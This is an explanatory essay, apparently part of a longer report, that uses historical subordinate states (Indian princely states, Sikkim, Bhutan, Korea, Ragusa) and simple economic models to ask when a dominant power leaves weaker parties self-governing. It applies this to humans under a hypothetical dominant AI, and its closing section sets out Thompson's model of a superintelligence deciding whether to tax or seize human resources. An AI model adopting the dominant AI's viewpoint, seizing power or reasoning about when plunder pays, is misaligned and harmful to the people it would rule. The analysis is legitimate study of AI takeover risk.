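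In 1981 and 1991, for example, the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 percentage points lower in districts where the ruler had died without a natural heir in Dalhousie's time. Such a death raised the probability of annexation by about 67 percentage points. If it affected roads only through annexation, annexation lowered the share by 13.4 divided by 0.67, or about 20 percentage points.

A later study, *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir 2024), repeated the estimates for schools, health facilities and roads using the 2001 and 2011 censuses. The table gives results from both studies.

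| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of direct rule | Same effect in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with a primary school, 1981 and 1991 | 77% | −1 point* | +5 points* |
| Villages with a middle school, 1981 and 1991 | 25% | −9 points | −1 point* |
| Villages with a local health subcentre, 1981 and 1991 | 8% | −5 points | −3 points* |
| Villages with a good road, 1981 and 1991 | 43% | −20 points | +1 point* |
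| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1991 | 80 | +27 | Not estimated |
| People below the poverty line, 1993 | 32% | +12 points | Not estimated |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The apparent advantage of British districts in farming also disappears once Iyer uses the instrument. The gap in schooling already existed under colonial rule. She estimates that direct rule lowered literacy by 3.5 percentage points in 1911, when only about 5% of the population could read and write.

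The princely states raised more revenue per person in the 1890s (3.42 rupees, against 2.47 in British India), but controlling for this barely changes the result. Iyer thinks the rulers' incentives are a more likely explanation for the difference. A prince could expect to rule for decades and lost his position if he governed badly enough. In 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had been in their posts for less than a year, and the usual penalty for poor performance was a transfer. States where Britain had deposed a ruler later did no better than British districts, which Iyer takes as evidence that bad government had lasting effects. Baroda was an exception. Britain deposed its ruler in 1875 and approved an adopted boy in his place, and by 1892 the state had introduced compulsory primary education.

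These results rest on only eight states whose rulers died without a natural heir in the relevant years, and Britain kept only four of them. A method that matches similar districts gives smaller effects. As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without natural heirs after 1858, when such deaths no longer led to annexation. Most of the differences disappeared, as they should, but those districts still had significantly fewer primary schools. All the princely states were subordinate to Britain, so the study cannot show how they would have fared as independent countries.

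Iyer and Weir attribute the later convergence to Indian government programmes for places with poor services. They date the closing of the gap to 2001, which may be too early for middle schools. The estimated middle-school shortfall was still 8.0 points that year, compared with 8.8 in 1991, and it stopped being statistically significant mostly because the estimate had become less precise. By 2011 it was close to zero. Other studies they review find that directly ruled areas have more private investment and less inequality in landholding. The princes seem to have provided better schools and roads for a time, but they did not govern better in every respect.

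Iyer suggests that local rulers may govern better than a distant administration if they can plan for the long term and are removed for serious failure. A dominant AI could supervise human governments in the same way. But in princely India the British decided what counted as misrule, without a vote by the rulers' subjects.

### When Britain left

British supremacy over the princes, known as *paramountcy*, ended with British rule in August 1947. The princes' treaties were with the British Crown, which decided not to transfer its rights over their states to India or Pakistan. This made more than 500 states legally independent, but the territory of the new Indian state surrounded most of them, and the army that had protected the princes' rule now belonged to India and Pakistan.

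Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, urged the princes to join one of the new countries while they could still get good terms. The Instrument of Accession gave India power over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. It left the states' internal government alone and did not commit them to any future constitution. Most princes had already given up control of roughly the same subjects to Britain, so the offer looked like the old arrangement with a new suzerain. Nearly all the states within India's borders had signed by 15 August.

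The limited terms did not last. Within months, India's States Ministry, under Vallabhbhai Patel, began merging small states into neighbouring provinces, while popular movements in many states demanded elected governments. By 1950, Iyer notes, all the states within India had the same legal and political system as the rest of the country. Because the princes had already given up their external autonomy, they had little left to defend the internal autonomy they had kept. The government promised them annual payments, known as *privy purses*, in exchange for their states.

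Hyderabad, whose Muslim Nizam ruled a mostly Hindu population, refused to accede. It signed a one-year standstill agreement with India in November 1947 and later appealed to the United Nations. After months of violence by a militia that supported the Nizam, Indian troops invaded on 13 September 1948, and the Nizam's army surrendered within five days. A delegation sent by the Indian government later estimated that at least 27,000 people, most of them Muslims, had died during and after the invasion. Britain, the Nizam's ally for a century and a half, did not intervene.

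The privy purses had stronger legal protection than any of the princes' earlier rights, because the Indian constitution guaranteed them. In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government proposed an amendment to abolish them, which narrowly failed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by decree, but the Supreme Court struck the decree down. Gandhi won a large majority in the election of March 1971, and parliament amended the constitution that December to end the payments. The courts had protected the payments only until the government had enough votes to amend the constitution. There were good democratic reasons for ending hereditary pensions in a poor country, but the princes had given up their states in return for them and could not take the states back.

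The princes faced an unusual version of the commitment problem, in which a new party replaced the one that had made the promise. An agreement with a dominant AI could fail in the same way if a newer system replaced that AI and did not consider itself bound.

### Sikkim and Bhutan

India also inherited two small Himalayan kingdoms whose foreign relations Britain had controlled. Sikkim became an Indian state in 1975, while Bhutan is still a separate country and a member of the United Nations.

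Their treaties with India already differed. Sikkim's, signed in 1950, explicitly made it a protectorate. India took over its defence, foreign relations and communications and could station troops anywhere in the country. An Indian official had headed Sikkim's administration since 1949. Bhutan's treaty of August 1949, which Refworld reproduces in full, gave India less power. India undertook not to interfere in Bhutan's internal administration, and Bhutan agreed "to be guided by the advice" of India in its external relations. India also returned about 32 square miles of territory and agreed to pay Bhutan five lakh rupees a year, in place of the compensation Britain had paid since annexing the Duars.

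The politics of the two countries also differed. Sikkim's ruler, the Chogyal, belonged to a Buddhist minority. About three-quarters of the population was of Nepali descent, but the electoral system gave them much less weight than their numbers justified. The Chogyal also pressed India to revise the treaty, hoping for a status like Bhutan's. In April 1973 large protests broke out against him, and he asked India for help. India restored order, but in return he had to accept an Indian chief executive and new elections. Indian intelligence officers supported his opponents, as one of the officers later recounted. The opposition won 31 of 32 assembly seats in 1974. In April 1975 Indian soldiers disarmed the palace guard, and the assembly voted to abolish the monarchy. In a referendum four days later, about 60,000 voters approved joining India and 1,500 opposed it.

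A vote held that quickly, with Indian troops in control, is poor evidence of how many people wanted union with India. But the grievance against the Chogyal was real. India could absorb Sikkim easily because it had an ally there that most voters supported, which fits Lake's account of rule through a local group. If a human government had treated many of its citizens badly, a dominant AI might likewise use their votes to end that government's autonomy.

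Bhutan also joined the United Nations in September 1971, which probably made it diplomatically harder for India to annex. But India had sponsored its application, so membership was partly a result of India's trust. The difference in treaties mattered more in day-to-day affairs, since no Indian official ran Bhutan's government. Bhutan's position between India and China does not explain why it fared better than Sikkim, which also lies between them, on the main route from Tibet to the Indian plains. According to Country Studies, some Indian strategists considered Bhutan a weak link in their defence against China, which would have been a reason to take it over too.

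Bhutan's kings were also more careful than the Chogyal. They widened their foreign relations slowly and with India's agreement, and they faced no opposition party that India could have used against them. Sikkim's fate made them harsher toward Bhutan's own Nepali-speaking minority. From the 1980s Bhutan restricted the minority's citizenship, and in the early 1990s about 100,000 people fled or were driven out, most to refugee camps in Nepal. Bhutan's autonomy did not protect these people, and the fear of losing it was part of the reason they were expelled.

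In 2007 India and Bhutan replaced the 1949 treaty. The *India-Bhutan Friendship Treaty* (2007), published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, drops the clause about guidance. The two countries instead agree to cooperate closely on their national interests, and neither may allow its territory to be used for activities that harm the other's security. Bhutan had already met this last requirement in December 2003, when its army attacked and closed the camps of Indian insurgents in the south of the country.

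In *India–Bhutan Treaties of 1949 and 2007*, Nga, Hiep and colleagues (2019) attribute the revision to Bhutan's growth into a mature sovereign state. This explains Bhutan's wish for a new treaty better than India's consent to it. India seems to have agreed partly because it gave up so little. Bhutan may still import arms through India only while India is satisfied that Bhutan's intentions are friendly. The new treaty also drops a 1949 provision that allowed three arbitrators to settle disputes, so Bhutan, with under a million people, must now negotiate them with India, which has more than a billion.

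Bhutan also depended on India for aid, fuel and most of its trade. In 2012 its prime minister, Jigme Thinley, met the Chinese premier, which worried Indian officials. In July 2013, days before the second round of Bhutan's election, India ended its subsidies on the cooking gas and kerosene it sold there. Indian officials gave an administrative reason. Thinley's party lost, and India restored the subsidies soon afterwards.

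## What kept subordinate states self-governing

Bhutan still governs itself, unlike most of the states that the Chinese, Ottoman and British empires left under their own rulers. Korea and Vietnam lasted more than four centuries as self-governing subordinates, and Sikkim lasted twenty-five years under India. No ruler fully estimated what direct rule would have cost, so the table gives the main obstacle to it instead.

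| Subordinate | What the dominant party received | Main cost of direct rule | Rival protector | How long it governed itself | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Deference, a quiet border and, at first, supplies for war | Tying down troops needed elsewhere | None until the 1870s | About 490 years, to 1882 | China curtailed it, then Japan abolished it |
| Vietnam | Deference and tribute | Revolt, which drove the Ming out in 1427 | None | About 450 years | France |
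| Ragusa | Up to 12,500 ducats a year, news, prisoner exchanges | Losing services that only a neutral city could provide | Spain and the papacy, later Austria | About 350 years | France |
| Wallachia and Moldavia | Tribute, food and bribes | Losing the bribes | Poland, later Russia and Austria | About 320 and 255 years under native princes | The sultan |
| Indian princely states after 1858 | Loyalty, and tribute from some | Risk of another rebellion | None | 89 years | Independent India |
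| Sikkim after 1950 | Control of a Himalayan border | Low, since most voters opposed the ruler | None it could use | 25 years | India |
| Bhutan after 1949 | Influence over foreign relations, later help against insurgents | Diplomatic embarrassment, and no local party to work with | China, at a distance | 77 years so far | No one |
| Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands | Exclusion of other countries' forces | Running services that the US now only subsidises | China | 32 to 40 years so far | No one |

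Korea, Vietnam and Ragusa each lost their self-government to a new power that their suzerain was too weak to keep out. In the other three cases where self-government ended, the dominant party or its successor took it away. People under a dominant AI would have more to learn from these last three cases, unless a newer AI displaced the first.

### Tribute against direct rule

A simple inequality describes much of the dominant party's choice. It is an illustration and does not come from any historian of these empires. Let T be the yearly tribute, including the value of services such as supplying news. Let R be the yearly revenue the dominant party would collect under direct rule, g the yearly cost of governing, and C the one-time cost of conquest. The discount factor δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, so a δ of 0.95 means that each year's income counts for 5% less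 than the previous year's.

Leaving the subordinate alone for ever is then worth T/(1 − δ), and taking it over is worth (R − g)/(1 − δ) − C. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the dominant party does at least as well by leaving the subordinate alone as long as

T ≥ R − g − (1 − δ)C.

Suppose that direct rule would raise revenue (R) of 100 a year and cost 70 a year to administer (g), that conquest would cost 200 once (C), and that the discount factor (δ) is 0.95. Direct rule would then bring in 30 a year after administrative costs, or 20 after also subtracting the cost of conquest, which is equivalent to 10 a year. An annual tribute of 20 is therefore enough to make leaving the subordinate state self-governing as profitable as conquering it.

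| Change from these values | Tribute needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Yearly cost of governing falls from 70 to 30 | 60 |
| Conquest costs nothing | 30 |
| Conquest costs twice as much | 10 |
| The dominant party is more patient (δ = 0.99) | 28 |
| Revenue under direct rule rises from 100 to 150 | 70 |

A yearly cost of governing protects the subordinate far more than an equal cost of conquest. Each unit of governing cost lowers the necessary tribute by a full unit, while a unit of conquest cost lowers it by only 0.05, because the conqueror pays it once and collects forever. The more patient the conqueror, the less the difficulty of conquest matters. An AI that expected to last for centuries might be very patient, in which case being hard to conquer would give people little protection against it.

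The subordinate must also be able to pay. If a state can raise only 50 by its own efforts, no offer it can make will keep it self-governing once g has fallen to 30. The inequality gives only the least that the dominant party should accept, and that party may demand more.

Lake uses a similar term, *governance costs*, for the expense of keeping an allied elite in power. That expense arises under indirect rule, so here it would be subtracted from T. It gives the dominant party a reason to take over or leave, whereas a high g gives it a reason not to take over.

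### When governing becomes cheaper

Vietnam is the clearest evidence that the yearly cost of holding a country matters. The Ming had already conquered Vietnam by 1407, so leaving could not save them the cost of conquest. They left twenty years later because holding it cost too much. Korea in 1637 is weaker evidence for this. The Qing had just shown that they could defeat Korea within weeks, so something other than the cost of conquest must explain why they withdrew.

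The closest published counterpart to the inequality is a model in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020). In the model, an imperial centre can let a weaker state collect its own taxes and send on a share as tribute, or send its own officials to collect that share. Tribute is cheap to arrange, but some of it never arrives because the local ruler cheats and middlemen take a cut. Direct collection brings in the whole share but has a fixed cost for roads, garrisons and clerks.

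Suppose a territory yields 100 and the centre is strong enough to claim 80. If only three-quarters of that tribute arrives, the centre loses 20, so it gains by collecting directly only if that costs less than 20. If the territory becomes twice as rich, the loss doubles, and the centre gains by collecting directly at any cost below 40. Both prosperity and better transport therefore push the centre towards direct rule.

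Better monitoring, by contrast, makes indirect rule more attractive. If 95% of the tribute arrives, the centre receives 76 without governing directly, and direct collection must cost less than 4 to be worthwhile. Butcher and Griffiths note that improved communications could favour indirect rule for this reason. An AI that could run a district with few resources could presumably audit a human government with few resources too, so its skill would not determine whether it preferred to govern directly or through people.

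Military strength has a small role in the model. A stronger army lets the centre demand a larger share, but usually does not change how it collects that share unless direct rule is also cheap or the territory is rich. The model's two test cases, the Oyo Empire in West Africa and Mysore in southern India, illustrate the argument but are too few to prove it. Oyo had no wheeled transport, and caravans in the nearby Asante Empire covered ten miles a day at most. Oyo took tribute from its neighbours and never moved to direct taxation, even when competition from other states grew. Mysore faced similar competition in a region with denser trade and better transport, and its ruler Tipu Sultan replaced tax contractors with his own officials.

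The cost of governing includes the cost of suppressing revolts. Garfias and Sellars studied Mexico in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Spanish Crown at first relied on local elites there, who kept order in return for taxes and labour. It moved to direct rule more readily where the population had collapsed, since fewer people were left to rebel and the elites had less to defend. But the danger of revolt does not always protect local rulers. *Indirect rule and mass threat* (Broman 2023) uses a formal model to show that rulers may govern directly when the chance of mass resistance is either very low or very high. Perhaps a ruler who expects an uprising does not trust a local elite to contain it. The inequality misses this because it treats tribute and the cost of governing as separate, although unrest can reduce tribute and raise the cost of governing.

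Governing also gets easier with practice. Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, asked people in 106 villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo about the periods since 1990, 249 in all, when an armed group had controlled their village. The groups often left taxation, justice and recruitment to the customary chief, even though they had the guns. They did so most often where the chief had a strong influence over the villagers, for example because he controlled land or was reputed to have supernatural power.

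The longer a group stayed, the more it governed directly instead of through the chief. It levied its own taxes on top of those the chief collected for it, and it took over his work as a judge. The chief had helped make this possible by persuading villagers that the group was legitimate. Henn and colleagues conclude that indirect rule is a temporary arrangement for rulers who lack local knowledge or acceptance.

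That conclusion fits Korea badly, since the Qing kept no officials there who might have learned to run it. It would be a much better fit for an AI that began by advising human governments, because the AI would learn their work by doing so.

### Services and institutions worth keeping

Ragusa's most valuable services depended on its neutrality. It therefore had a high T and a low R in the inequality, because a conqueror would have gained the city's customs revenue but lost most of the news it supplied.

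The calculation also depends on who receives the tribute. The Danubian principalities' bribes gave Ottoman officials a personal reason to oppose annexation, regardless of what the treasury would have gained. This fits a remark by Naseemullah and Staniland (2017) that the interests of a state's agents better explain detailed differences in how colonial powers ruled. People might lose this protection under an AI that did its own administration, because there would be no officials to bribe.

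A subordinate's own institutions can also be worth keeping. Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011), in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, argue that the more centralised the weaker party already is, the more the stronger one tends to rule through it. They reason that a conqueror can use a working government if there is one, but has to build one if there are only scattered villages. They tested the theory on colonial empires and on relations between national and regional governments today. Korea's long-established bureaucracy fits it well.

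An existing tax office can also make direct rule cheaper, as the East India Company discovered in Bengal. Gerring and colleagues treat prior centralisation as one important influence among many, so Bengal does not refute them. But it does show that competent institutions protect a subordinate only while the dominant party prefers to work through the subordinate's own leaders. If the dominant party can keep the officials after removing the ruler, their competence may make the ruler easier to replace.

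### Rivals and buffer states

Rival protectors helped Ragusa and the Pacific island states stay self-governing, but rivalry brought tighter control to Korea and Moldavia. The Indian princes had no other protector after 1858 but still kept their states for almost ninety years. So a rival protector was neither necessary nor reliably helpful, and the larger record suggests that being caught between two rivals is usually dangerous.

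Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, defines *state death* in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By her count, one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. A protectorate counts as dead under this definition even if it keeps its own courts, taxes and king, so these figures can't show how often states lost their internal autonomy.

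*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) estimated how a state's circumstances changed its risk of dying. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer independent, but each fears that the other will seize it, and neither can credibly promise not to. Poland disappeared in this way between 1772 and 1795, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves.

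The same fear can be included in the inequality as a yearly expected loss from restraint. If a rival might take a state that is left alone and attack from it, and this risk gives the dominant party an expected loss of 15 a year, the tribute needed in the first example rises from 20 to 35. The subordinate has done nothing to cause the increase and may be unable to pay it.

A newer data set, from Lemke's *How States Die* (2025), supports the finding. It also includes *territorial contenders*, groups such as the government of Somaliland that control territory without foreign recognition. The book's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* finds strong evidence that buffers die more often. It finds no support for the idea that territorial disputes explain both why a state is a buffer and why it dies. Buffers are more likely to lose wars, which partly explains their higher risk.

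Butcher and Griffiths would expect rivalry to matter less. In their model, competition makes a weaker state's foreign policy more valuable to control, but a suzerain can control it without governing the country. Competition alone therefore gives the suzerain no reason to move from tribute to direct rule. This holds only if the suzerain can rely on the subordinate. India could rely on Bhutan, but the Ottoman sultan could not rely on Moldavia.

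Fazal and Lemke also find that a state's power has little to do with whether it survives. This is mildly encouraging for weak parties, since it suggests that survival depends a good deal on where they are and who wants what they have. But the studies cover only states, none of which was as far ahead of the others as a dominant AI would be of people.

### Reputation among other subordinates

A dominant party with many subordinates may decide not to annex one for fear of alarming the rest. If annexing one state would add 15 a year to the cost of controlling the others, the tribute needed in the first example falls from 20 to 5. Britain's promise of 1858, addressed to all the princes at once, is the best example of this kind of protection.

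The decade before that promise is evidence against it. Hundreds of princes watched Dalhousie annex states and did not stop him. In Iyer's data, Britain took territory covering 34 modern Indian districts between 1848 and 1856, 28 of them by refusing to recognise an adopted heir or by alleging misrule. Many princes had given up the right to deal with one another, so their alarm did Britain little harm until the soldiers rebelled.

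Similarly, Korea kept sending tribute to China after the Yongle emperor annexed Vietnam. Subordinates can punish a dominant power for breaking faith only if they learn of the breach and can act together in a way that hurts that power.

### Shared norms

Beliefs about proper conduct restrained strong states most clearly in their dealings with one another. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European states took no territory by force from each other's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although one of his data sets records eighteen wars within Europe over the same period. European governments recognised each other as civilised powers with lawful boundaries, and the small settler populations in the colonies feared that a war between Europeans would encourage their subjects to revolt.

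The same governments were meanwhile conquering much of Africa and Asia. Their rules protected Britain's colonies from France but did nothing for the people who lived there. Several powerful AIs might likewise agree to respect one another's territory, and people might have no more say in that agreement than colonial subjects had in the rules between empires.

After 1945 a broader norm against conquest spread through the United Nations Charter and regional organisations, and Fazal finds that violent state death almost ceased. The norm protected borders better than self-government, since a dominant party that has promised not to take territory can still choose who governs it. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and took no land. Britain had done much the same in India after 1858, when it deposed princes but did not annex their states.

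It is also uncertain how much the norm itself achieved. Another chapter of Lemke's book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), finds that in the developing world death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for recognised states, which the norm is supposed to protect. A new book by the political scientist Dan Altman, summarised by the Dickey Center (2026), finds that large conquests have become rarer but small, targeted seizures have continued. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, now describes the norm as crumbling.

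Shared norms may have made self-government more secure in some places, but they were not essential. Korea kept its own government under the Qing even though Korean officials despised the Qing.

### The states that did not survive

The table includes only states that lasted long enough for historians to study them as self-governing subordinates. This creates *survivor bias*, the error of judging what helps things survive by looking only at the survivors.

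Suppose a dominant party receives a tribute of 20 from each of a hundred small states. Fifty have good land that would yield 130 under direct rule, and fifty have poor land that would yield 90. With the other values as in the first example, the necessary tribute is 50 for the rich states and 10 for the poor ones, so the dominant party annexes the rich states and leaves the poor ones alone. A historian who later studied only the fifty survivors would find that each had paid 20 and kept its government, and might conclude that paying 20 had kept them safe, even though the fifty annexed states had paid the same amount.

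Britain took 269 of the 415 modern Indian districts that Iyer studied, all but one of them by 1856. It then showed restraint for ninety years, but the districts still under princes had poorer farmland. The princes may have kept their states as much because of their poor soil as because of British good faith.

The remedy is to start from a full list of states at some date and follow them all forward, including those that disappeared. According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. In a review of the book, the political scientist Gleditsch objects that it also counts as state deaths some cases in which a contender merely replaced the government, as can happen in a revolution. Official lists also omit places that the great powers never recognised. Lemke's data, which begin in 1810, partly fill this gap.

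Fazal finds that about half the states that lost their independence through violence since 1816 later regained it, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of whether they did. Poland regained independence in 1918 after more than a century. But its revival depended on the defeat or collapse of all three empires that had divided it, and people could not count on a dominant AI collapsing.

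### Self-government at another's pleasure

Even if a subordinate state escaped all these dangers and its suzerain never interfered, it would not be free by the republican standard of non-domination.

Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, applies that standard to relations between states. Scholars usually sort hierarchies by how far they rest on coercion or consent. He thinks this is unworkable because it is hard to tell whether a weak state has freely agreed to something when a strong one is waiting for its answer. He instead uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between interference, which means worsening someone's options, and domination, which means being able to interfere without having to take their interests into account.

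Interference can occur without domination. Someone with power of attorney may interfere in another person's affairs without dominating them, because that person can withdraw the power. Lanoszka compares the United States' role in Western Europe in the early Cold War to this arrangement, since European governments largely wanted the American presence.

Lanoszka's example of domination is Mytilene, a Greek city that revolted against Athens in 428 BC. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men, then changed its mind the next day. Lanoszka thinks the reprieve made the city's position plainer, because its survival had depended on a vote in which it had no part. Pettit also describes a less visible kind of control, which he calls *invigilation*, in which the stronger party watches and would step in if the weaker one chose wrongly. If the weaker party always chooses acceptably, the stronger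 one never needs to step in, so two centuries without Qing interference do not show that Korea was free of this kind of control.

Nearly every state in the table fails Pettit's test. The Pacific island states come closest to passing, because their voters can end the compacts. People under a dominant AI would fail it almost by definition, since they could not force the AI to respect their interests.

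One reply is that secure self-government in practice matters more than a written right to it. Korea governed itself for centuries without a written right to do so, while Awadh had six treaties with the East India Company and still lost its self-government. The inequality suggests measuring this security by how much more tribute a state provides than it needs to. In the first example, a state paying 25 is safe only until the cost of governing it falls below 65, while a state whose services are worth 60 is safe until that cost falls below 30. Someone planning a life, a business or a school could reasonably prefer a wide margin without a charter to a narrow margin with one.

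The reply is good where the margin is wide and lasting, but republicans can answer that the subordinate does not control it. The dominant party can often narrow the margin deliberately, by building roads, training officials or learning a chief's job from the chief. An AI able to improve its own methods of government could lower g whenever it chose to make the effort. The margin is safest when it depends on something the dominant party cannot supply for itself, as Ragusa's depended partly on Spain's trust.

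## A dominant AI that taxes rather than plunders: Thompson's model

The Ottoman sultans could have emptied Ragusa's warehouses, but they collected a yearly tribute instead. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when a superintelligent AI would make a similar choice. He assumes that the AI gives human welfare no weight. It might, for example, want only to make paperclips, and need zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four settings, weakening people's position each time, and concludes that the AI would often leave them something even when they could not resist.

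### Punishment and flight

In the first setting, people can still punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or cutting its supply of electricity. The AI moves first, so it has to predict whether they would carry out the threat. They will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by accepting it. If people would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, the threat is believable and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose only 3 from the theft, they do better to let it pass, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too expensive. An AI could exploit that tolerance by stealing many small amounts. The game has only one round, so people cannot build a reputation for punishing small thefts at a loss.

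In the second setting, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other areas, and people can move part of their production to one of those areas. To keep them from moving it, the local AI takes less than it could. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". The logic comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that local governments compete for residents who are free to move.

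This works only if the rival takes less than the local AI would, which Thompson assumes. He also assumes that the local AI can respond to a rival only by taking less. In the 1880s China responded to Japan's interest in Korea by supervising the Korean government more closely. An AI could likewise respond by closing its borders, and some assets, such as a zinc mine, cannot be moved at all.

### One AI and no way out

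Thompson takes his third setting from the economist Mancur Olson. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also fought the bandits who raided it. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. A *roving bandit* takes what he can and leaves, so his victims have little reason to produce more than they can hide. A *stationary bandit* keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. His victims keep the rest, so they go on working, and over time he collects more than he could by raiding.

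Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who takes a third of all income gains a third of any increase, so he will keep spending on roads or policing as long as each extra dollar raises the country's income by at least three dollars. The same self-interest leads him to raise taxes until a further rise would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue.

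Thompson applies this to a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, s what it gets in each later year after a seizure, and T the yearly tax it could collect instead. As before, δ is the discount factor, which is higher the more patient the AI is. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing if T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to

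δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing, and the left-hand side allows for the fall in its later income if it seizes. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.67. The table shows what each policy is worth to the AI, including when s is 45.

| Discount factor | Taxing for ever | Seizing now, if s is 10 | Seizing now, if s is 45 |
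|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 145 |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 120 | 120 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 505 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 4,555 |

When s is 45, the condition requires a discount factor of at least 60/55, or about 1.09. An AI that values the future less than the present has a discount factor below 1, so it cannot meet the condition. Seizure brings the AI more in the first year (100 instead of 40) and in every later year (45 instead of 40), so it gains more by seizing however patient it is.

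Thompson rules this case out at the start by assuming that T is larger than s. He reasons that people who have lost everything have little incentive to keep producing. This assumption is sensible if the AI needs people to work the mines. If its own machines can work the mines, s depends on what the machines can do, not on people's incentives.

Patience protects people in Thompson's model because seizure brings a one-time gain but lowers income afterward. It had the opposite effect in the earlier comparison of tribute with direct rule, where a patient conqueror accepted a one-time cost in return for permanently higher revenue. In both cases, an extremely patient AI would largely ignore the one-time sum and choose the arrangement that brought in more each year.

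### Whether human output would be worth preserving

In a footnote, Thompson explains that he expects human output to stay valuable because of *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others. Suppose that an hour of the AI's time could produce 10 units of zinc or 100 machine designs, while an hour of human work could produce one unit of zinc or one design. The AI would then give up 10 designs for each unit of zinc it made, while people would give up only one. The AI therefore does better to design machines and let people supply the zinc.

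The essay *why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that trade benefits both sides in Ricardo's theory only because either can refuse it. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still put the Portuguese to work at whatever they did best, but he would decide whether they benefited. This is consistent with Thompson's argument, which requires only that the AI would want people's output, not that it would pay for it.

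A more serious difficulty is that people use land and energy that the AI could use itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Ricardo's principle does not imply that people can make more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence can. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them. In the same way, when s is 45, the AI could collect 40 a year from people who farm and mine, or get 45 from the same land and energy without them.

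Even the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the comparative-advantage argument, allows that if energy can be turned into computing power, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. He thinks most people might keep well-paid jobs because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni (2026) cites Smith in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In Mohseni's own model, trade alone cannot keep people as well off as before once an AI is independent enough of them.

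Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all useful work and computing power keeps growing. Average wages are higher than before, and wages do not fall to zero, because each worker still saves some computing power. But no one can earn more than it would cost to do the same work by computer, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Specialisation does not prevent this, because work that is essential for growth has to expand with the rest of the economy. A fixed human workforce cannot expand it, so AI takes on that work too.

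Restrepo's workers sell their own labour in a market, which people under a dominant AI might not be able to do. His ceiling on wages still suggests a ceiling on T, since the AI could not take more than people produced. Nothing similar limits s, which could keep rising as the AI found better uses for land and energy.

Others also expect people's advantage to be temporary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that comparative advantage will keep people relevant in the short term, but that in the long run AI will become too capable and too cheap for this to apply (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says the jobs still left to people include checking AI systems' work and telling the systems what people want, and it calls people's advantage in the second job "strictly provisional". Checking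 is valuable partly because unchecked work can create liability, which a dominant AI would not face. Knowing what people want would be of little use to an AI that gave their welfare no weight.

Thompson's third setting therefore best fits a period when an AI is already dominant but still needs people to run mines, farms and power stations. How long that period lasts would depend largely on how fast the AI could build machines to replace those workers.

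### How patient a dominant AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that loses power can no longer collect taxes, even if its backups survive. If a newer system has one chance in three of displacing the ruling AI each year, the ruling AI's discount factor is at most two-thirds, even if it cares equally about every year in which it rules. Olson makes the same point about kings. Subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", because a ruler who expects to fall soon gains by confiscating whatever he can, like a roving bandit.

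Good investment opportunities have a similar effect. If the AI could grow the resources it seized by 50% a year, 100 now would become 150 next year, which also gives a discount factor of two-thirds. With s at 10, an AI that could grow seized resources faster than this would seize everything at once, even if it expected to rule for a million years.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This list is incomplete, because a perfectly far-sighted AI would also seize everything if s were larger than T. But among AIs that still need human output, he is right that the short-sighted ones are more dangerous. Some AI safety researchers would nevertheless like AI systems to be short-sighted, since a system that cares only about its current task has little reason to gather power for later. Both views can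 be right, because short-sightedness could make an AI less likely to become dominant but more likely to plunder if it did.

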